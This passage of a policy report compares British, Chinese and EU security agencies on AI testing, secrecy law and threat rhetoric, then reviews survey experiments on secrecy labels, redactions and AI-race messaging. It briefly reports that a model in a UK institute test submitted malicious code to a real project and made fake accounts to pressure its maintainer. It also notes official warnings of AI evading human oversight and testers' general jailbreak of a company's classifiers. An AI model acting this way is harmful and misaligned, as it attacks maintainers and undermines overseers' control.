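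Even a complete count couldn't establish why officials chose their words. An analyst may write the same sentence out of sincere fear of China, out of desire for a larger budget, or because it was in last year's report. Changes in wording are more informative when the facts stay much the same. CAISI found Chinese models behind American ones in September 2025 and again in July 2026. The first announcement quoted Lutnick on "adversary AI". The second had a British co-author, quoted no politician, and included a paragraph on how the simulated network differed from a real one. The harshest language in the first announcement came from a politician rather than the testers, although the testers had also chosen to count Communist Party narratives.

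## Comparisons of security establishments in the United Kingdom, China and the European Union

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the United States, so it can't show whether the NSA and its partners behave as they do because they are security agencies or because they are American. Comparing them with agencies in other countries helps to separate these explanations. If agencies with similar jobs act alike under an elected parliament and under a one-party state, the job is probably the reason, but if they don't, laws and political leaders matter more.

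Britain is a weaker test than it looks because the American NSA and its predecessors have shared intercepted messages with GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, since the 1940s. A habit the agencies have in common may have spread from one to the other. China is a more independent case. The European Union is useful in another way because it has no spy service comparable to Britain's or China's. Its officials deal with the same AI companies but have no code-breaking or hacking of their own to protect.

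| | United Kingdom | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A civilian institute with intelligence partners, if the company agrees | Developers and the internet regulator, before a public launch | A regulator that can demand access |
| What the law keeps secret | Anything that comes from the intelligence agencies or concerns them | State secrets, broadly defined, and a looser class of "work secrets" | Trade secrets that companies hand over (member states guard their own state secrets) |
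| How officials describe rivals | By name, mainly Russia, China and Iran | As "hostile forces", with two American models named in 2026 | Mostly as suppliers on whom Europe depends too much |
| Who can object | Companies can refuse a test, and MPs can question officials | Companies and researchers, mostly in private | Companies can go to court |

### The AI Security Institute and GCHQ

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's research laboratory. It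 would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of GCHQ that helps defend British networks. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

In a statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the institute's new name better reflected what the team had always done. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, instead saw a pivot away from safety towards national security. Kyle was largely right about the security agencies' involvement, since the advisory board already included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser when the institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new language probably had more to do with politics. Kyle spoke three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing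 about safety" would not win the AI future, and the US government renamed its own testing body four months later.

The links with the agencies have a practical benefit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with expertise in hacking, intelligence analysis and judging how an attacker would behave. The company gave them versions of its models without safeguards, internal documents, and live scores from the classifiers that screen requests. The testers then built a jailbreak so general that Anthropic had to redesign part of its defences. Although Anthropic had reason to flatter its partners, it had no reason to invent a vulnerability in its own product.

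Under the UK's Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without permission, whether or not it does harm. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts from disclosure anything that GCHQ supplies to another public body. If GCHQ gave the institute a finding about a model, the institute could refuse to release it without considering whether release would benefit the public.

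However, the institute publishes a good deal, including the July 2026 tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NCSC does too, even though it is part of an intelligence agency. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites NCSC figures from March 2026 on a simulated attack against a company. In eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on the attack to completing more than half of it, for about £65 per attempt. The NCSC added that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the United States, a similar result from the NSA's benchmark would be classified.

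In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute also published an investigation of this incident in October, although it was embarrassing. This suggests that the institute cares about more than its reputation, but Anthropic also knew about the incident, so it might have become public anyway.

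CAISI is a good comparison for the British institute because both do similar work, have intelligence partners and went through similar name changes. CAISI cut back its publishing in June 2026 on instructions from the White House, while the British institute carried on. Working closely with intelligence agencies is therefore not enough to make a testing body publish less, and CAISI's cutback looks more like a political decision. But the British institute also has more reason to publish. It tests mostly foreign companies' products, so bad results rarely embarrass a British company, and it has little influence abroad unless people read its work.

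### MI5's warnings and a single assessment

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has gone further than most agencies in publicly discussing AI that escapes human control. In an October 2025 speech, its head, Sir Ken McCallum, said MI5 had to consider autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, though he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", The Independent reported. A House of Lords Library briefing cited the speech and added that nobody knows how likely this is.

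A year later McCallum was more specific. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he gave the most weight to biological weapons but said this danger was "not yet realised". He said MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to plan attacks. He also said people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation are mostly missing here, since McCallum distinguished what had happened from what might happen. However, outsiders cannot check his claim about terrorists because he gave no figures or cases.

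In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could reshape hacking within months rather than years. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by mid-September, but observers had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Three months is too short to call the forecast wrong, and attacks often come to light late.

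McCallum launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5 in the 2026 speech, to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Rediff, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026). The centre draws on the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. MI5 warned of a danger and gained a new centre in the same speech, as the institutional-interest explanation predicts. But somebody has to sort real threats from hype, and ministers will still decide how to respond.

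The centre is MI5's third of this kind, after those for terrorism and hostile states. McCallum said it should help avoid conflicting assessments from different agencies, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. Philip Davies, a scholar of intelligence at Brunel University, described this British preference for agreed assessments in "Intelligence Culture and Intelligence Failure in Britain and the United States" (2004). He argued that Americans tend to use the word "intelligence" for a finished analysis, which each agency produces in competition with the others. British officials tend to use it for secret information, which departments then assess together in committees that seek agreement. The American system is prone to disputes over agencies' responsibilities, while the British one is prone to groupthink.

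If Davies is right, a British agency will find it harder to push an extreme estimate of its own than the US Air Force did in 1960, but outsiders will also find it harder to notice a bad estimate. The dissenting footnotes in the missile estimates recorded who disagreed, and historians later used them to judge each service. If the institute's testers think MI5 exaggerates what a model can do for a terrorist, a joint assessment may hide that disagreement from ministers as well as the public. The centre could avoid this by recording dissents.

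Culture only partly explains what agencies conclude, however. In 2002 the competing American agencies and the consensus-seeking British committee both concluded that Iraq had weapons it did not have. They shared much of their evidence and many of their assumptions, which probably mattered more than their different procedures.

### China's security ministry speaks about AI

China's Ministry of State Security handles foreign spying, counter-intelligence and secret policing. Since 2023 it has also run a busy public WeChat account that warns citizens about foreign spies. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry cautioned developers about relay services, which are grey-market platforms that pass Chinese users' requests on to foreign models such as Claude.

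Its minister, Chen Yixin, published a much broader article on 13 September in the internet regulator's magazine. According to Martin, Chen listed six main risks, beginning with threats to "political security", which in practice means Communist Party rule. He feared that "hostile forces" would use faked videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China or mention China's own hacking.

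Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought Chen's article showed that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared mission (Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026)). Chen did write in those terms, but he was a security minister writing for Chinese officials shortly before a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, so he was unlikely to sound conciliatory.

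Bigo's idea that security professionals notice the dangers their own tools can find applies well beyond the NSA and its focus on hacking. Most of McCallum's warnings are about terrorists and hostile states, which MI5 investigates. Chen's ministry looks for subversives and spies, and much of its list is about them. Such different governments are unlikely to have produced this pattern by coincidence. But what counts as subversion depends on the political system. No British or American agency has the job of keeping one party in power, and a rumour that Chen's ministry treats as an attack on the state might be ordinary political gossip in London.

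### Secrets law and travel limits

China's legislature revised the state secrets law in February 2024, effective that May. State secrets already included a broad category of scientific and technological matters. The revision added "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if leaked. It also tightened the rules that restrict foreign travel and new jobs for a set period after someone leaves a post with access to secrets. When officials disagree over whether something is a state secret, the secrecy authorities decide, not an independent court.

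The revision also requires government bodies to review their secrets every year and release those that no longer need protection, so Chinese lawmakers evidently recognise overclassification as a problem too. The category of "work secrets" resembles the American label "controlled unclassified information". Officials in both systems wanted a way to restrict material that did not qualify as secret. Neither government wanted to imitate the other, so the similarity supports an organisational explanation.

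Travel limits seem to go beyond people with access to official secrets. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports to its parent company. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither showed that the Ministry of State Security gave the orders.

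The fear of detention has some basis, since Canada arrested a senior Huawei executive in 2018 at America's request. Companies that worry about competitors hiring their staff may also welcome the travel limits. Agencies in both China and the United States want to keep knowledge from leaving. American officials with clearances also have to report foreign travel, but American law usually lets an engineer at a private company avoid this by declining a clearance. If the reports are accurate, Chinese engineers cannot opt out of the limits.

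### Open weights from a secretive state

The Chinese government does not simply hoard secrets, since it lets Chinese companies regularly give away some of the most capable models in the world. Chen also criticised "closed-source ecosystems", which here mostly means American ones. In talks with American officials and companies, Chinese officials warned against any ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, which relays the Financial Times.

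Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to release their model weights. They lack the advanced chips to run models for foreign customers, many of whom would hesitate to send data to China anyway, so free downloads are an effective way to win users. The government gains influence over technical standards and can present itself as generous to poorer countries. It also gives away little to its main rival, because American companies already have stronger models. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and officials still allowed it to publish its weights, that would show a real commitment to openness.

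Companies that release weights still keep a lot secret. They rarely publish their training data, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed. Outsiders can download Kimi K3 but can't find out how many smuggled chips, if any, were used to train it.

Outsiders do not know whether China's Ministry of State Security approves of this arrangement. If it objected, political leaders overruled it in favour of industrial policy. The White House similarly left open-weight models out of the NSA's review. Political leaders in both China and the United States seem to put the industry's growth ahead of whatever control their agencies might want.

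### Chinese regulators and the loss of control

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, does far more than the spy ministry to decide which models the Chinese public can use. Public AI services have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. A 2024 technical standard sets out the required tests, which include at least 2,000 questions about harmful content. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Much of this is censorship, and the first category of harm covers violations of "core socialist values".

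China publishes a numerical pass mark, while the American threshold is classified. Publishing a censorship rule helps to enforce it because developers learn what to suppress, whereas publishing an attack technique from a hacking test might help attackers. Still, the Chinese rule shows that a government can announce a threshold without releasing the whole test, as De Mooy proposed for the United States.

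Chen did not mention extinction or suggest slowing AI development, as The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* points out. A day after his article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration issued a new, non-binding governance framework that identified "loss of control" as a core risk. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

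The most alarming AI warnings in these texts do not come consistently from spy agencies. MI5 raised the loss of control in Britain, but in China the regulator and a party journal raised it, while the security minister wrote about propaganda and foreign spies. Chinese leaders may have become more worried between September and November, or *Qiushi* may have been addressing foreign governments before further negotiations. A journal essay is not binding, so new legal duties for Chinese developers would be much better evidence of real concern.

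### A regulator with no intelligence mission

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to judge whether the developer is complying if the information it provided is not enough. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through the company's online service or other technical means.

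In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fine. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, though it may leave out trade secrets.

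RUSI calls the contrast between these published powers and the classified American threshold "arguably the heart of the matter". The AI Office doesn't break into foreign networks, so it has no reason to value a model that can, or to keep a security flaw secret for later use. Like any regulator, it can still gain authority and staff by stressing danger. European rules also leave some information secret, since companies send detailed safety reports to the AI Office in confidence.

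RUSI also reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. It might fine them over what it learns in a test. The British institute cannot fine anyone, which may be why Anthropic gave it unprotected models and live data. A company compelled by law may hand over only the minimum. The rules also leave room for argument, because the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it.

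The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the member states' responsibility. France's AI evaluation institute, founded in 2025, answers partly to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. European security agencies are therefore involved in testing AI at the national level, outside the AI Office's authority.

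### Allies lose American models

None of these powers helped Europeans in June 2026, when the American export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commission could not start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models until August. Even then, officials can examine a model offered in Europe under the Act but cannot force a company to offer it there.

The Commission warned Washington that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the affair further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that Commission officials acknowledged both the models' cybersecurity risks and their value for defence. Europeans kept older models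 such as Opus 4.8 and lost only the newest ones.

European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with countries investing jointly in models and chips as they once did in aircraft. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access to them through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

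The economic evidence supports Röttger's view. Woodward and Rogoyski, who teach at the University of Surrey, say that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. At that rate, if a leading model costs £1 billion today, its equivalent in three years would cost between £8 billion and £43 billion. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access, running models on domestic machines, and keeping open-weight models in reserve. In Britain, a group including the arms makers BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, which would benefit the companies and might also benefit British security.

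The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American restriction meant to protect an advantage over China may push allies towards Chinese technology. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow development at the frontier. An agency concerned only with the foreign threat should treat both points as serious drawbacks of a restriction, but nothing in Lutnick's letter suggests that he did.

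In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to an MP that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

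A senior American official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure first, which would justify a short delay. But the official also said the reason was that "they're American companies" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*), which is about ownership rather than danger. The NSA entrusts some of its own secrets to GCHQ, so few foreign bodies would be safer recipients than one that works with GCHQ. Political direction is the more natural explanation for the request, which came from the White House and which nothing published suggests the NSA wanted.

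On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release, a change he had lobbied for. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and copyright, had argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A British law could oblige companies to submit models they sell in Britain for testing, but a company under pressure from the US government might delay the sale.

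### Unequal evidence

Outsiders learn about these governments from very different kinds of sources, which distorts any comparison. American officials leak, companies sue, and judges publish internal emails. The British public gets speeches and letters to MPs, while the law keeps most intelligence records secret. GCHQ did not let its mathematicians take credit for inventing public-key cryptography until 1997, about twenty years after Americans published the idea. Foreigners studying China rely mainly on official articles, anonymous reports and occasional leaks.

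Outsiders may hear about a larger share of disputes over AI secrecy in Washington than in Beijing, which would make American agencies look more divided than they are and Chinese agencies more united. The different emphases of Chen, the regulator and *Qiushi* might reflect a real disagreement, a division of labour or just different editors. No court ruling or leaked memo settles the question, as Judge Lin's ruling did for parts of the Anthropic dispute.

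Comparisons with the United States also flatter the European Union because its powers are new. They mostly compare the text of an EU law with the conduct of US officials. Executive Order 14409 looked voluntary and limited on paper too, ten days before the Commerce Department forced two models offline.

Studies of intelligence have also concentrated heavily on the English-speaking countries, which is partly why Davies and Kristian Gustafson edited *Intelligence Elsewhere* (2013). A similar imbalance persists in public information about AI. British and American testers published detailed results on the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Chinese security officials ran similar tests before its release, they have not published the results.

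## Experiments and surveys on secrecy and threat messages

A warning about Chinese AI or a "secret" stamp affects policy only if it changes what somebody believes or will accept. Securitisation theory assumes that such messages can persuade an audience, but the disputes of 2026 can't show whether they did, because nobody knows what the same people would have thought without the messages. Experiments solve this problem by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text. The groups should otherwise be much alike, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the text.

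Psychologists and political scientists have run a fair number of these experiments on secrecy in foreign policy, but few on AI.

### Documents marked secret

People may use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging quality, a habit that Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested in three experiments. One used hypothetical foreign policy problems to see whether people gave secret information more weight than public information. The researchers described the other two, which used real government papers, in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

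In one experiment, participants read two papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute. Some participants learned that the State Department's paper had been classified, and others that the Council's had. Most participants thought whichever paper had the "classified" label was more accurate and better reasoned. Swapping the label mattered because a paper that was simply better written would have done well in both groups.

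In the other, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who believed it had once been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate than people who believed it had always been public. They also thought the officials who relied on it had made a wiser decision.

*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports a small effect. On a scale from 1 to 11, the average quality rating was 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, a difference of 0.53, or about 5% of the scale's range. Richey does not give the number of participants or how much their ratings varied, so it is hard to compare this result with others. An extra half point would not make a bad report look good, but it could change which of two similar reports is rated higher. For example, a secret report that deserved a 6.9 would be rated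 7.4, above a public report that deserved a 7.2.

Trusting a secret document a little more is sometimes reasonable, since spies can learn things that newspapers can't. But the participants could judge the text directly, so they had less reason to rely on its secrecy. Officials have also classified documents as trivial as a memo about a family day.

These experiments apply better to a senator in a classified briefing than to the public. When the NSA warned about encryption in December 2026, ordinary readers saw its conclusion but had no secret document to evaluate. Richey predicts that the heuristic also affects intelligence professionals. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023) gives this prediction some support, reporting that US agencies strongly prefer classified sources to open ones, sometimes reducing accuracy. However, analysts may prefer secret sources because collecting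 them is their agency's job.

An experiment on professionals would be feasible. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rate the accuracy and usefulness of information, but they varied the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information, not its secrecy. Adding a "secret" label to that design would test whether analysts make the same mistake as other people.

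The label can also divide people. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research by Victoria Parker and colleagues on claims that somebody had censored information about subjects such as vaccine risks. Readers reacted differently depending on their politics. A hidden report about AI could have the same effect if opinions about AI became more partisan.

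### Black boxes on the page

Governments often release documents with passages blacked out. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested how readers react to this, using the crash of TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but some people believe that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government hid it.

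Participants first read a balanced summary of both accounts. One group then read three real government documents supporting the official explanation. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so they appeared censored but contained every word the first group saw. A control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant more belief in a conspiracy.

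Nyhan and colleagues ran the experiment on 2,524 people in 2014 and on 2,515 others in 2015. In 2015 they added a note explaining that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. In the table, believers are people whose average score was above the middle of the scale.

| What people read | Average score, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average score, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
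|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

Among 1,000 people like those in the 2014 study, about 260 would believe in a conspiracy if they saw no documents. Seeing the complete documents would reduce that to 180. With parts blacked out, 240 would still believe, so the government would lose 60 of the 80 people the complete documents would have persuaded. Because of sampling error, the true loss could be between about 20 and 100. In the 2015 study, the loss was 40 out of 90.

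This is a large share of the documents' benefit but a small change in opinion overall. In 2014, the average scores differed by 0.15 standard deviations. This means that if you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who saw black boxes would be more suspicious about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the boxes had no effect.

Giving an official reason for the redactions did not remove the effect. It may have made the effect smaller, but the difference between the two years is well within the margin of error. A proper test would compare redactions with and without a reason in the same experiment. Nyhan and colleagues also expected people prone to conspiracy theories to react more strongly, but found no sign of this.

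People who read the redacted documents were no more suspicious than people who read recipes, and in 2015 they were less suspicious, so an agency can't use these results to justify publishing nothing. A heavily redacted CAISI report on an American model might reassure people slightly, though less than a complete one. But the recipe readers hadn't been refused documents they had asked for. Critics who asked the White House for its review framework and did not get it might well be more suspicious than people who never knew it existed.

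Secrecy made people trust the fighter-jet papers more and the crash documents less. One likely reason is that readers saw the full text of the formerly secret fighter-jet papers, while readers of the crash documents could see that parts were still withheld. The government was also the suspect in the crash. The NSA might therefore gain credibility by declassifying an old finding and lose some by releasing a heavily redacted page, but nobody seems to have tested this with documents about AI.

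### Which reasons for secrecy people accept

Polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action. In 2012, they were more willing to support open military action against Iran's nuclear programme than a secret operation. However, people may oppose a secret operation only because they expect it to fail, and a poll can't distinguish that from a dislike of secrecy.

Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020) used three survey experiments to isolate the effect of secrecy. Some people learned that the government had kept its involvement in a conflict secret, while the descriptions of the conflict and its outcome stayed the same. Americans slightly preferred openness but cared much more about whether the operation succeeded, even when secrecy gave the government no practical advantage. If people felt the same way about AI, they would forgive a secret review that prevented a disaster, but they would rarely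 find out whether the review had prevented one.

The government's reason for secrecy also affects how people react to it. In the experiment reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, people generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more accepting if the secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less accepting if it helped the government avoid criticism at home. Neil Chilson made a similar distinction when he accepted a classified hacking benchmark but not secrecy about how the review works.

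This gives officials an incentive to cite sensitive information whatever their real reason for secrecy is. Atomic Energy Commission staff hid the plutonium report to avoid lawsuits, which is the kind of reason people find hardest to accept, and they also kept that reason secret.

Officials can also reveal part of a secret anonymously. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments in which such disclosures could raise support for military force, because people took them as a sign that the policy would succeed. Much of what the public knows about the NSA and AI comes from unnamed officials, but the findings may not apply there, since a leak about a delayed model is very different from one about a war.

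### Messages about an AI race

The closest test of official language about AI and China comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
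- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should benefit all of humanity, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking.

Afterwards, people said whether they thought the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The security official's message had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's message had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%.

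This result is some evidence that officials can't easily persuade the public to support a race. But even the participants who read no article had just learned that a race was beginning, so the experiment compared stronger race language with weaker race language. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used a capable chatbot.

Opinion shifts more when researchers change the facts as well as the wording. In a 2015 American experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 61% of people supported autonomous weapons that would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives, compared with 41% for weapons that were offensive and no more effective. People can reasonably prefer a more effective weapon, so the 20-point difference does not measure persuasion by wording.

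A similar problem affects a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults. Support for developing AI-enabled weapons was 39%, rising to 53% if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) pointed out that this echoes how defence officials describe the AI race, although Gallup described the condition as other nations, not China specifically. The 14-point rise shows that many people's support depends on what rivals do, but not that they would believe an official who told them a rival was building such weapons.

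Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that randomly vary how officials describe Chinese AI are hard to find. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered seven countries but varied the design of regulations, not the description of a threat. In its survey data, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. An online pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, tested a story about a national conflict driven by AI. The estimated probability that the United States and China would agree to a robust pause was 19% with the story and 13% without it. The increase is the opposite of what one might expect from a frightening story, but with only 42 participants it could easily be due to chance.

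### What Americans say about China and AI

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% chose at least 6, and 37% chose 10. Respondents did not have to weigh leadership against anything else, and support looks much weaker when people do.

In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and only 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April survey in which a majority favored stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead. By October, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government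 to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

People don't always see developing AI faster than China and slowing its development as conflicting aims. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but many also wanted development to slow down. Polls can therefore show either support for or opposition to a president who cites China as a reason not to slow down.

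Views also differ by party. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans, but only 34% of Democrats, thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In the same survey, Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. The published measurements all put Chinese models months behind American ones. Official warnings may have contributed to this mistake, but so may news about cheap Chinese models, and a single survey can't separate their effects.

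Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the AI commission he had chaired. "At least somewhat likely" over 20 years is easy to agree with, and a smaller share, 43%, chose "very likely".

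### Testing the people who decide

Experiments on people who hold office are rare, even though voters don't decide whether to classify a benchmark or delay a model. In the largest one on AI, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails stressed either technological competition or ethics, and each contained a story, expert information or a plain description of the organisation that sent it. According to The Living Library, one story was about growing competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

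Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%. The competition theme did no better than the ethics theme, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024) reports that this held regardless of party. A considerable strength of the experiment is that the emails went to real offices that did not know they were taking part. But engagement meant only clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which an assistant may often have done, and state legislators don't receive intelligence briefings.

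The survey experiments have the opposite weakness, since they measure beliefs but participants' choices have no consequences. Participants in the redaction study spent less than five minutes on the documents and answered immediately. An official may hear the same warning every week for years from colleagues whose careers depend on it, and may also hear rivals dispute it. Repetition could make the effect much larger than in a survey, or expert criticism could cancel it. None of these experiments examines why an agency chose its words.

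The two government statements on encryption of 2 December 2026 would suit a better test. Researchers could randomly assign network managers to receive either the NSA's warning or the calmer joint statement, then check three months later how many in each group had begun replacing their encryption. Congressional staff could read the same texts with and without a "formerly secret" label, then divide a fixed budget between the NSA and a civilian testing body.
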